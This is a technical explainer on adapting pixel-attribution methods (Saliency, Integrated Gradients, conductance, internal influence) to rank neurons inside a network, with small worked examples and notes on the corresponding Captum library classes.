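# Saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP as baselines for finding important neurons

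## From scoring pixels to scoring neurons

Attribution methods divide a neural network's output on one input among the parts of that input. If a network labels a photograph "cat", an attribution method gives each pixel a score, and a high score means that the pixel mattered for the label. Saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP are four common attribution methods, based on ideas from 2013 to 2017. All four can also score each neuron inside the network, so they can be used to rank neurons.

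Researchers use pixel-scoring methods on neurons because a new question about neurons may not have its own method yet. For example, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, wanted to find the neurons that reveal how a network arrives at a class, and knew of no earlier work on that question. The pixel methods work backwards from the output through every layer, so a researcher can stop at the layer of interest and read off a score for each neuron there.

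### Layers, neurons and gradients

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

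Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the image and produces one value at each position. All the values from one filter form a channel, or feature map. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation page describes a network that takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and whose first convolutional layer has 12 channels of 32 by 32 positions. "Neuron" here means one channel at one position, so the layer has 12,288 neurons to rank, compared with 12 channels.

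The gradient of the output with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes slightly and its neighbours stay put. If the gradient for a neuron is 3, raising its activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing gradients. It starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. For an input value x_i that acts on the output f through hidden activations h_1, h_2 and so on,

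∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂f/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i).

Backpropagation uses the gradients for the hidden neurons, ∂f/∂h_j, to compute the gradients for the pixels, so a program that computes a pixel gradient has already computed a gradient for every neuron between that pixel and the output.

### Scores for one prediction and scores for a class

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network F, an input x = (x_1, …, x_n) and a neutral input x′. The attribution is a list of n numbers (a_1, …, a_n), where a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction F(x). People who blame an event on a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The neutral input allows a similar comparison by representing absence, and in image recognition it is a black image.

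The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and the methods measure it differently. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes influence, which is how sensitive the output is to a neuron, from attribution in the strict sense, which is how much of the output a neuron accounts for. A plain gradient measures influence and needs no neutral input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, criticises gradients for describing the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Leino and colleagues suspect that both kinds of measure are useful. This report uses "attribution score" for both, meaning the number a method gives to one pixel or one neuron, for one output, on one input.

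Such a score describes a single prediction. To find which neurons matter for a whole class, such as *cat*, researchers usually combine the scores from many images. This rarely works for pixels, because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame and so no pixel has a fixed role. It can work better for hidden neurons. Leino and colleagues tested this on five randomly chosen classes in VGG16, an image classifier. They set pixels or hidden neurons to zero, most influential first, and tracked the network's output for the class. They ranked influence using either the image's own scores or the average scores for its class. The two rankings worked almost equally well for hidden neurons, but not for pixels. However, the hidden neurons came from a fully connected layer, where neurons aren't tied to positions in the image. A neuron in an early convolutional layer has a fixed position, like a pixel, so the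 result may not carry over to those layers.

### Cutting the network in two

The step from pixels to neurons takes one piece of notation. Pick a hidden layer and split the network f there. Let h be the part that turns an input into the activations of the chosen layer, and let g be the part that turns those activations into the output. Then

f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h for short.

Leino and colleagues call this pair, g and h, a slice of the network. The part g takes a list of numbers and returns a score, which is all a pixel method requires of a function. The definition by Sundararajan and colleagues doesn't require the n input values to be pixels. So we can apply the method to g instead of f, using the activations h(x) as input instead of the image.

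If a method compares the input with a neutral input x′, applying it to a layer requires neutral activations for that layer. Shrikumar and colleagues get these by running x′ through the network and recording the activation of every neuron, which gives h(x′). The total to divide among the neurons is the same whichever layer is chosen, because g(h(x)) − g(h(x′)) equals f(x) − f(x′).

The chosen layer supplies all of g's inputs only if everything the output depends on passes through that layer. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues require the chosen neurons to be "necessary and sufficient to compute" the output. The networks that Vu and colleagues describe meet this condition because each layer depends only on the one before. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer. If the cut is at a bypassed layer, g has another input that receives no score. Gradients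 for the layer still exist, but its neurons' scores may not account for the whole change in the output.

The notation also doesn't show that activations, unlike pixels, can't take every combination of values. Any setting of the pixels is still an image, if an odd one, but a layer's activations all come from the same image and constrain each other. Since g accepts any combination of activations, including those no image produces, a score at a hidden layer can depend on how g behaves on inputs it never receives in the full network.

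### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses the word "baseline" for two unrelated things, and both come up whenever someone ranks neurons with these methods.

In work on attribution methods, "baseline" means the neutral input x′. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word this way, and it has the same meaning in the title of *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), where "XAI" is short for explainable AI. In most of machine learning, a baseline is an existing method that a new one is compared with. Vu and colleagues use this second meaning in their appendix, where they list Saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP under the heading "Baseline". All of these except Saliency also need a neutral input.

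From here on, *reference input* means the neutral input, and *comparison method* means an existing method used for comparison. "Baseline" on its own means a comparison method, except in software, where the `baselines` setting holds the reference input. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* also uses the word for the reference input, in a column showing whether a method requires a "Baseline aka Reference".

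The layer versions of DeepLIFT and of methods related to Integrated Gradients use a baseline input of all zeros unless the user supplies another. This input is often a uniform grey rather than black, because many image networks expect the user to subtract the average colour of the training images from the pixel values first.

### Captum and its three families

Captum is an open-source library that gives many attribution methods a common interface in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced it in *Captum* (2020). Vu and colleagues used it to run all four of their comparison methods. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the methods into three families. The last column of the table uses the example network from above, which takes 32-by-32 colour images and has a layer of 12 channels.

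| Family | What receives a score | What the scores account for | Size of the result for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | each input value | the network's output | 3 × 32 × 32 |
| Layer attribution | each neuron in a chosen layer | the network's output | 12 × 32 × 32 |
| Neuron attribution | each input value | the activation of one chosen neuron | 3 × 32 × 32 |

Ranking neurons requires layer attribution, although "neuron attribution" sounds like the right choice. Neuron attribution scores the pixels that drive a single neuron, which the user has to pick beforehand. In the examples on Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page, the user picks the neuron (4, 1, 2), meaning channel 4 at row 1 and column 2, and gets back an array the size of the input image. Layer attribution returns one score for each of the 12,288 neurons in a single call.

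It is easiest to choose the wrong Captum class when using Saliency. Captum's *API Reference* lists layer versions of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, but no "Layer Saliency". It does list Neuron Gradient, which it describes as the analogue of Saliency for a particular neuron. That class computes the gradient of the neuron with respect to the image, but ranking neurons requires the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron.

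PyTorch's official tutorial *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) adds to the confusion by describing layer attribution as tracing a hidden layer's activity back to input features. The code just below that description instead picks a class and computes how the neurons in a hidden layer contribute to the score for that class, which matches Captum's own definitions.

In the layer family, the user also specifies a `target`, the class whose output the scores should explain. Captum uses whatever the network returns, which may be logits or probabilities. Softmax makes each class's probability depend on every logit, so a neuron can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the logit for "dog". Neuron rankings can therefore differ between logits and probabilities, and a paper that doesn't state which it used is harder to reproduce.

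### A network small enough to score by hand

A network with one input and two hidden neurons will serve as the worked example. The hidden neurons are

h1 = x and h2 = ReLU(2x − 1),

and the output is

g(h1, h2) = min(1, h1 + h2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2).

The input to explain is x = 1, and the reference input is x′ = 0. The output stage comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, whose version has two inputs in place of this network's two hidden neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues use a single-variable version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Both groups chose the function because it flattens. In this network, the output stays at 1 once h1 + h2 passes 1. This is called saturation, which means that the output depends on a neuron but does not respond to small changes in it.

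| x | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference input) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The activations h1 and h2 both go from 0 to 1 between the reference input and the input, and so does the output. A method satisfies completeness if its scores in a layer add up to the change in the output, so under such a method the scores of h1 and h2 add up to 1.

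The two neurons start and end with the same activations but differ in between. h1 rises steadily with x. h2 stays at zero until x passes 1/2 and then rises twice as fast, and by x = 2/3 the output has stopped changing. The function g is symmetric in its two arguments, so a method that uses only g and the activations at the two ends has no basis for scoring the neurons differently. To distinguish them, a method must also use h, the part of the network before the cut.

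## Saliency: the gradient at a hidden layer

Saliency is the simplest of the four methods, because its score is just a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for pixels. They start from a linear classifier, whose score for class c on an image I is

S_c(I) = w·I + b,

where w holds one weight for each pixel and b is a constant. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a particular image I₀. The first-order Taylor expansion gives the weights of that function:

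w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its weight. A pixel in a colour image has three weights, and Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three absolute values. A single backward pass produces the scores for the whole image.

S_c is the logit, not the probability. Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images to maximise either the logit or the probability of a class, and the images that maximised the probability were less clear.

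"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested saliency by using the scores to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The network had learned only from image labels, so the gradients evidently carry some information about where objects are. However, part of the result comes from a separate colour-based segmentation step, and the test did not examine hidden neurons.

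### The same gradient, one layer up

For a hidden layer, we replace the pixels with activations. With g_c for the part of the network above the layer, ending in the logit for class c, the saliency of neuron j is

s_j = |∂g_c/∂h_j|, evaluated at the activations h(x).

Like any gradient, saliency measures the effect of a tiny change. It doesn't measure how much the neuron's activation changed, so a neuron with an activation of 0 on an image can have the highest saliency in the layer.

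The operation directly above the layer strongly affects the scores. Simonyan and colleagues give the rules for passing a gradient back through common layers. A ReLU passes the gradient on if its input was positive and otherwise returns zero. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, passes the gradient to the position that held that value. If the example layer with 12,288 neurons feeds into max-pooling over non-overlapping 2-by-2 windows, at most 3,072 neurons can have a saliency above zero on any one image, even if others were only just below the largest value in their window.

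At the last hidden layer, the logit for a class is usually a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the gradient for each neuron is its weight for that class. Ranking the neurons by saliency therefore means sorting these weights, which are the same no matter which images the researcher uses or how many.

### Neurons with different activation scales

Comparing gradients works better for pixels than for neurons because all pixels share one range of values. Neurons in the same layer can have very different ranges. Take two neurons with activations a = 0.1 and b = 10, and an output of

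g = 5a + 0.5b = 0.5 + 5 = 5.5.

The gradients are 5 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, so Saliency scores the first neuron ten times higher. But setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output by 0.5, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 5.

In a ReLU network, the scale of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 100, its activation becomes 100 times larger. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network's output stays the same for every input. Doing this to the first neuron reduces its gradient from 5 to 0.05 and reverses the ranking, so two networks that behave identically can have different saliency rankings.

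The plain gradient is the right measure for finding which neurons, including currently inactive ones, would change the score most if each were nudged by the same small amount. But researchers who rank neurons usually want to know which ones the score depends on, and for that the activation matters too.

### Gradient × activation

The usual correction is to multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation. The product estimates how much the output would fall if we set the neuron to zero. This follows from the Taylor expansion of g around the current activations, with a change of −h_j in neuron j and no change elsewhere:

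g(h) − g(h with h_j = 0) ≈ h_j · ∂g/∂h_j.

In the example above, the products are 0.5 and 5, which match the effects of setting each neuron to zero. The estimate is exact because g is linear. It is also exact at the last hidden layer, where the output is a linear function of the activations. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its product, because multiplying the activation by a constant divides the gradient by the same constant.

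Gradient × activation is useful mainly because it is fast. It estimates every neuron's effect from one forward and one backward pass, whereas measuring the effects directly takes a separate run of the upper network for each neuron, or 12,288 runs per image for the example layer. The estimates often agree well with the measured effects, as a later section shows.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying the gradient by the input pixels implicitly uses an all-zero reference input. At a hidden layer, the implicit reference is zero for every activation. This generally differs from h(x′), the activations that a black image produces, because bias terms in earlier layers can activate neurons even when every pixel is zero. If a neuron's activation is 0.8 on the reference input and 1.0 on the image, it has changed by only 0.2, but gradient × activation multiplies the gradient by the full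 1.0. Multiplying the gradient by h_j − h_j(x′) instead estimates the effect of returning the neuron to its reference value. Attribution patching, a method for language models, uses the same formula with the reference activation taken from a second input.

### When the gradient is zero but the neurons matter

Both scores can fail completely in the small network from the previous section, where h1 = x, h2 = ReLU(2x − 1) and the output is min(1, h1 + h2). The table shows the scores at three inputs.

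| x | h1 | h2 | Output | Gradient for h1 and h2 | Gradient × activation for h1 | Gradient × activation for h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, gradient × activation works well because the two products add up to the output. The plain gradient gives both neurons a score of 1, even at x = 0.4, where h2 is inactive. At x = 1, the output is saturated, so both gradients are zero. Both methods therefore give the two neurons a score of zero, even though these neurons produced the whole output.

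In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) regard saturation as a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks and note that it can affect part of a network as well as the whole.

The Taylor estimate at x = 1 is correct: removing either neuron alone has zero effect. If we set either h1 or h2 to zero and leave the other at 1, the output stays at 1. It falls to 0 only if we set both to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that methods that change one input at a time miss saturation just as gradients do. When either of two neurons can keep the output unchanged without the other, a score based on removing one at a time will be zero for both.

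A softmax adds its own saturation. In a network with two classes, the gradient of the probability p of one class is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. If two images have the same gradient of the logit difference, the gradient of p is therefore about 25 times smaller for an image classified with 99% confidence than for one classified with 50% confidence. When researchers add up these gradients over a class, the low-confidence images dominate the total. Using logits removes this effect, but saturation inside the network can remain.

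### When the score is large but the output barely changes

Gradient × activation can also give a unit far too high a score. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a single hidden unit, y = x, and an output of ReLU(y − 1). They place the input just below 1, where the gradient is 0, but the failure occurs only when the input is just above 1. At x = 1.01, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient × activation gives the unit a score of 1.01, about a hundred times the output. Setting the unit to zero would lower the output by only 0.01.

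Shrikumar and colleagues give a similar example with a threshold of 10. Gradient × input is 0 just below the threshold and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output hardly changes. The same neuron can therefore have very different scores on two nearly identical images.

The constants in the upper layers account for both this failure and the one in the small network. If those layers contain only weighted sums, constants, ReLUs and max-pooling, then around almost any given input

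g(h) = Σ_j h_j · ∂g/∂h_j + a constant.

At x = 1 in the small network, the products are both 0 and the constant is 1, so the constant accounts for the whole output. In the example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the product is 1.01 and the constant is −1. Gradient × activation can't distribute the constant among the neurons, so its scores don't always satisfy completeness.

Even without a constant, the estimate can be too high for an individual neuron. Suppose the two largest activations in a max-pooling window are 1.0 and 0.9, and the output equals the pooled value. The neuron with the largest activation has a gradient of 1, so its gradient times its activation is 1.0. But if we set that neuron to zero, the pooled value becomes 0.9, and the output falls by only 0.1.

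### Saliency in Captum

Captum's `Saliency` class returns the absolute values of gradients by default (`abs=True`), and `abs=False` keeps their signs. Unlike Simonyan and colleagues' method, Captum doesn't combine the gradients for a pixel's three colour channels, so the result has the same size as the input.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient affects how we read a neuron ranking. A neuron with a gradient of −3 lowers the class score when its activation rises, and one with a gradient of 3 raises it. The two neurons tie under absolute values but fall at opposite ends of a signed ranking. Summing scores over many images widens the difference, because positive and negative scores can cancel when the signs are kept.

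Since Captum has no layer version of Saliency, a user who wants hidden-layer saliency has two main options.

Captum's `LayerGradientXActivation` computes gradient × activation for a chosen layer, or the plain gradient if `multiply_by_inputs=False`. Neither version takes the absolute value, so the user has to add that step to match `Saliency`'s default behavior. The documentation calls the plain gradient "local" attribution and the product "global" attribution, but both describe a single image.

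The other option is to split the network into h and g, run the image through h, and apply `Saliency` to g with the activations as its input. `Saliency` returns absolute values unless the user sets `abs=False`. This option takes more work because g has to run as a separate function. If a skip connection carries other values around the chosen layer, the user can pass them to g through `additional_forward_args`, and Captum doesn't score them.

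| Captum call | Score for neuron j | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| `LayerGradientXActivation`, default settings | gradient × activation | kept |
| `LayerGradientXActivation` with `multiply_by_inputs=False` | gradient | kept |
| `Saliency` on g, default settings | absolute value of the gradient | removed |
| `Saliency` on g with `abs=False` | gradient | kept |

A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam* suggests recovering the gradient by dividing the output of `LayerGradientXActivation` by the activations. This fails for inactive neurons, where it divides zero by zero. Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` avoids the division by returning the gradient directly.

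The gradient also depends on whether the user selects the layer before or after a ReLU. In many PyTorch networks, a convolution and the ReLU after it are separate modules. If the user selects the convolution, Captum scores the values before the ReLU, and the gradient is zero for every neuron that the ReLU switches off. Those neurons can have large gradients if the user selects the ReLU instead. In the small network at x = 0.4, the gradient for h2 is 0 before the ReLU and 1 after it. Gradient × activation is 0 in both places, because the gradient is zero before the ReLU and the activation is zero after it.

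The example network in Captum's documentation for `Saliency` returns probabilities, so anyone who copies the example with a similar network will get gradients of probabilities. Captum accepts a modified forward function, so the user can leave out the softmax and compute gradients of the logits.

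## Integrated Gradients at a hidden layer

Saliency and gradient × activation both use the gradient at a single point, the image itself, so both give zero when the output has stopped responding there. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a whole path from the reference input x′ to the image x. The path includes the part before the output saturates. For pixel i, the score is

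IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference input to the image. If the reference input is black, the points in between are dimmed copies of the image. For example, α = 0.3 gives the image at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along this line, and the factor in front of it is the total change in the pixel's value.

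For the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference input of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

The scores always account for the whole change. A short step along the path changes the output by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its own small change. Adding up the steps gives

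Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This is completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds for networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers.

Completeness gives the scores the same total for any smooth path from x′ to x, but different paths can divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a symmetry argument. Two inputs should get equal scores if swapping them never changes F and their values equal each other both on the reference input and on the image. The straight line is the only path that guarantees this for every function.

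### Two paths through a hidden layer

For neurons, Integrated Gradients follows a path from the reference activations h(x′) to the image's activations h(x). There are two natural choices of path, and people use the name "Integrated Gradients" for both.

One is a straight line between the two activation vectors. It comes from treating g, the part of the network above the layer, as if it were the whole network:

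score_j = (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂h_j dα, with the gradient taken at h(x′) + α(h(x) − h(x′)).

The other moves the image in a straight line, as before, and follows the layer's resulting activations. Because the layers below are nonlinear, these activations usually trace a curve.

The two paths give the same scores in two common cases. The first is a convolution that acts directly on the image, with its values read before the ReLU. Its activations are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so a straight line of images produces a straight line of activations. The second is the last hidden layer, when the output is a logit. The gradient of the logit with respect to that layer's activations is constant, so on either path each neuron's score is its weight for the class times its change in activation. In the layers between, the two paths can give different rankings.

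Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, use the straight line between activation vectors, but they score concepts such as "striped", represented as directions in the layer's activation space, instead of single neurons. In one test, a small network had learned to recognise whether a red or green bar in a noisy image was horizontal or vertical, so colour was irrelevant to the task. A method based on plain gradients still found a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers, while the integrated version didn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of integration, because the plain method also averaged only the signs of the gradients, so tiny gradients counted as much as large ones, whereas the integrated method averaged the scores themselves.

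### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues arrived at the curved path from the pixel scores. They used the chain rule to split each pixel's Integrated Gradients score among the neurons of a hidden layer. The share of pixel i's score that flows through neuron j is

Cond_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dα,

with both gradients taken at x′ + α(x − x′). We can picture these shares as a table with a row for every pixel and a column for every neuron. Each row adds up to that pixel's Integrated Gradients score. Each column adds up to the neuron's total conductance, which is the number that ranks neurons. The whole table adds up to F(x) − F(x′), so conductance satisfies completeness in every layer that carries everything the output depends on.

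Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute. Their TensorFlow implementation needed several extra gradient operators and scaled badly, so they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that nobody needs the table to get the column totals. The total conductance of neuron j is

Cond_j(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dα.

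On the straight path, pixel i has the value x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i), so x_i − x′_i is simply the rate at which the pixel changes with α. We can write it as dx_i/dα and move the sum over pixels inside the integral:

Cond_j(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) · [Σ_i (∂h_j/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dα)] dα.

By the chain rule, the sum in square brackets is the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes with α. Therefore

Cond_j(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα) dα.

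The pixels no longer appear in the expression, which is now the general formula for integrated gradients along a path, with the layer's activations as the inputs and the curve they trace as the path.

The result also gives a short recipe. Let x^(k) be the point k/n of the way from the reference input to the image. With n steps,

Cond_j(x) ≈ Σ_k ∂F(x^(k))/∂h_j · [h_j(x^(k)) − h_j(x^(k−1))], for k = 1 to n.

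Each term is a gradient times the change in activation over one step. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all neurons in the layer at once. With n = 1, the sum reduces to the gradient at the image times h_j(x) − h_j(x′), which is gradient × activation with the reference input's activation subtracted. Conductance repeats that estimate over many short steps, so it also includes the part of the path where the gradient isn't yet zero.

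### Both paths on the small network

In the small network, h1 = x, h2 = ReLU(2x − 1) and the output is min(1, h1 + h2). Both activations and the output go from 0 to 1 as x does.

On the straight line, both activations equal α, so the output is min(1, 2α), which stops rising at α = 1/2. Each neuron's gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, and each neuron scores 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

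On the curve, h1 = α and h2 = ReLU(2α − 1). The output stops rising at α = 2/3, when h1 has risen by 2/3 and h2 by 1/3. Later changes don't count because the gradient is 0, so the conductances are 2/3 and 1/3.

Both pairs add up to 1. With a finite number of steps, the recipe gives a total slightly below 1. It gives 0.6 and 0.2 with 10 steps, and 0.66 and 0.32 with 100.

Integrated Gradients along the straight line can't distinguish between the neurons, because it uses only g and the activations at the two ends. The line also passes through activations that the network never produces. At α = 1/4, both activations on the line are 1/4, but in the network h2 is 0 whenever h1 is 1/4. The line and the curve meet only at their ends. The symmetry argument for the straight line is also weaker here, because h1 and h2 play the same role in g but not in the network as a whole.

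Conductance uses only activations that come from some input, which is an advantage if g behaves strangely elsewhere. However, it gives h1 more credit because h1 rises earlier as x goes from 0 to 1. In an image network with a black reference input, a neuron that responds to a dim picture can get more credit than one that needs full brightness, even if both are equally active on the image itself. It is debatable whether the first neuron is more important, since the dimmed copies are part of the method and not the task.

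The curved path can also give a high score to a neuron that is inactive on the image. Suppose the input x is 0 for the reference input and 1 for the image. One neuron's activation is x, while another's rises from 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The output is the sum of the two activations, capped at 1/2. It reaches the cap at x = 1/4, when each activation has risen by 1/4, and stays there, so each neuron has a conductance of 1/4. The second neuron gets half of the total although its activation is 0 on both the reference input and the image. The straight line gives it a score of 0 because its activation is the same at both ends.

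### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues' internal influence, in the form that Dhamdhere and colleagues compare with conductance, follows the same curve but leaves out the change in activation:

influence_j(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

Internal influence is the neuron's average gradient as the input moves from the reference to the image. In the small network, both gradients are 1 until α = 2/3 and 0 afterwards, so both neurons score 2/3. Their scores sum to 4/3 instead of 1, so internal influence doesn't satisfy completeness, but it avoids the two zeros that Saliency gives at x = 1.

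A score that leaves out the change in activation can have the wrong sign as a measure of what a neuron contributed. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example with a single hidden neuron whose activation is −x, and an output equal to that activation. Moving from the reference input of 0 to the input of 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. Internal influence gives the neuron a score of +1, while its conductance is −1. The positive score correctly describes sensitivity, since raising the activation would raise the output, but on this input the activation fell and lowered the output.

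The same mismatch can occur in a ReLU network when a neuron is less active on the image than on the reference input. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found wrong signs in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

Internal influence, like Saliency, depends on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation. Conductance and the straight-line score multiply the gradient by the change in activation, so the scale cancels out.

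### Which Captum class computes which score

| Score | Path through the layer | Change in activation included | Scores in the small network | Captum class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line Integrated Gradients | straight line from h(x′) to h(x) | yes | 1/2, 1/2 | `LayerIntegratedGradients` |
| Conductance | curve traced as the image changes | yes | 2/3, 1/3 | `LayerConductance` |
| Internal influence | curve traced as the image changes | no | 2/3, 2/3 | `InternalInfluence` |

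Captum's source code shows that `LayerIntegratedGradients` follows a straight line between the layer's activations. The documentation mentions a straight line from references to inputs, which could mean a line between images or between activations. The class runs the network on the image and on the reference input, records the layer's activations for both, and passes them to the ordinary `IntegratedGradients` routine in place of the images. That routine places points at even or uneven intervals on the line between the two activation vectors, takes a weighted average of the gradients at those points, and multiplies it by the difference between the vectors. To get the gradient at each point, the class runs the network on the original image and overwrites the layer's output with the interpolated activations.

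`LayerConductance` instead interpolates between the reference input and the image. At each point it records the layer's activations and gradients, then multiplies the gradients by the change in activation to the next point. This is Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje's method, except that Captum takes the gradient at the start of each step rather than the end. The difference disappears as the number of steps grows.

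`InternalInfluence` also interpolates the image, but only averages the gradients. Its documentation describes it as similar to Integrated Gradients with the layer as input. That description fits `LayerIntegratedGradients` better, because internal influence doesn't follow a straight line between the layer's baseline and actual activations or multiply by the change in activation.

The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" refers to two different methods. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje use it for their version of conductance, which is `LayerConductance` in Captum. Captum's `NeuronIntegratedGradients` class instead explains the activation of one chosen neuron in terms of the pixels.

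In Captum's documentation, the examples for `LayerIntegratedGradients` and `LayerConductance` both use `conv1`, a 12-channel convolution. If that convolution acts directly on the image, the two paths coincide there. A user who tries both examples would then see nearly identical scores, and might wrongly expect the classes to agree in deeper layers.

### Steps, cost and the convergence delta

By default, all three classes use 50 steps and place the points by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for approximating an integral with a limited number of evaluations. The user can choose evenly spaced points instead. `LayerConductance` uses the rule only for the positions of the points, because the changes in activation already act as the step sizes. It evaluates one extra point to get 50 changes.

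Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if they don't.

Captum can do this check. With `return_convergence_delta=True`, `LayerIntegratedGradients` and `LayerConductance` also return, for each image, the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. `InternalInfluence` lacks this option because its scores have no fixed total to compare with.

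A small delta shows only that the numerical approximation is good enough in total. Errors in different neurons can cancel, and the path or the reference input may still be a poor choice. In the small network, both (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3) have a delta of zero.

A delta that stays large however many steps we use has a different cause, such as a skip connection around the layer. `LayerIntegratedGradients` overwrites only the chosen layer, so the skip connection carries values from the original image at every step. The scores then add up to the effect of changing the layer alone, but the delta compares their sum with the effect of changing the whole input. `LayerConductance` does change the values in the skip connection along the path, but it doesn't attribute their effect to any neuron in the layer.

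According to Captum's comparison of algorithms, Integrated Gradients runs a forward and a backward pass for each step on each example, so computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a class with 1,000 images, the default of 50 steps takes 50,000 passes in each direction, compared with 1,000 for Saliency. Captum normally processes all steps in one batch, so a batch of 100 images becomes 5,000 inputs. If that exceeds the available memory, setting `internal_batch_size` splits the work into smaller batches.

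Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje timed their version of conductance on a small handwritten-digit classifier. It took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while multiplying the gradient by the total change in activation took about 14 seconds. Their implementation handled one image at a time, so better batching would have narrowed the gap. Using 100 steps instead of 10 made almost no difference to the accuracy of the scores in their ablation test.

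### How the reference input changes a ranking

Every score that satisfies completeness measures a change from the reference input, so using a different reference input can change the ranking of the neurons even if the image and the network stay the same. The choice of reference input matters most for a neuron that is already active on it.

Suppose neuron p responds to dark regions and neuron q responds to stripes. Both are in the last hidden layer, and the logit for the class is 3p + 2q. On the image, p = 1.0 and q = 0.5, so the logit is 4.0. The table compares a black reference input with a grey one that produces some activity in q.

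| Reference input | p on the reference | q on the reference | Logit on the reference | Score of p | Score of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Grey | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

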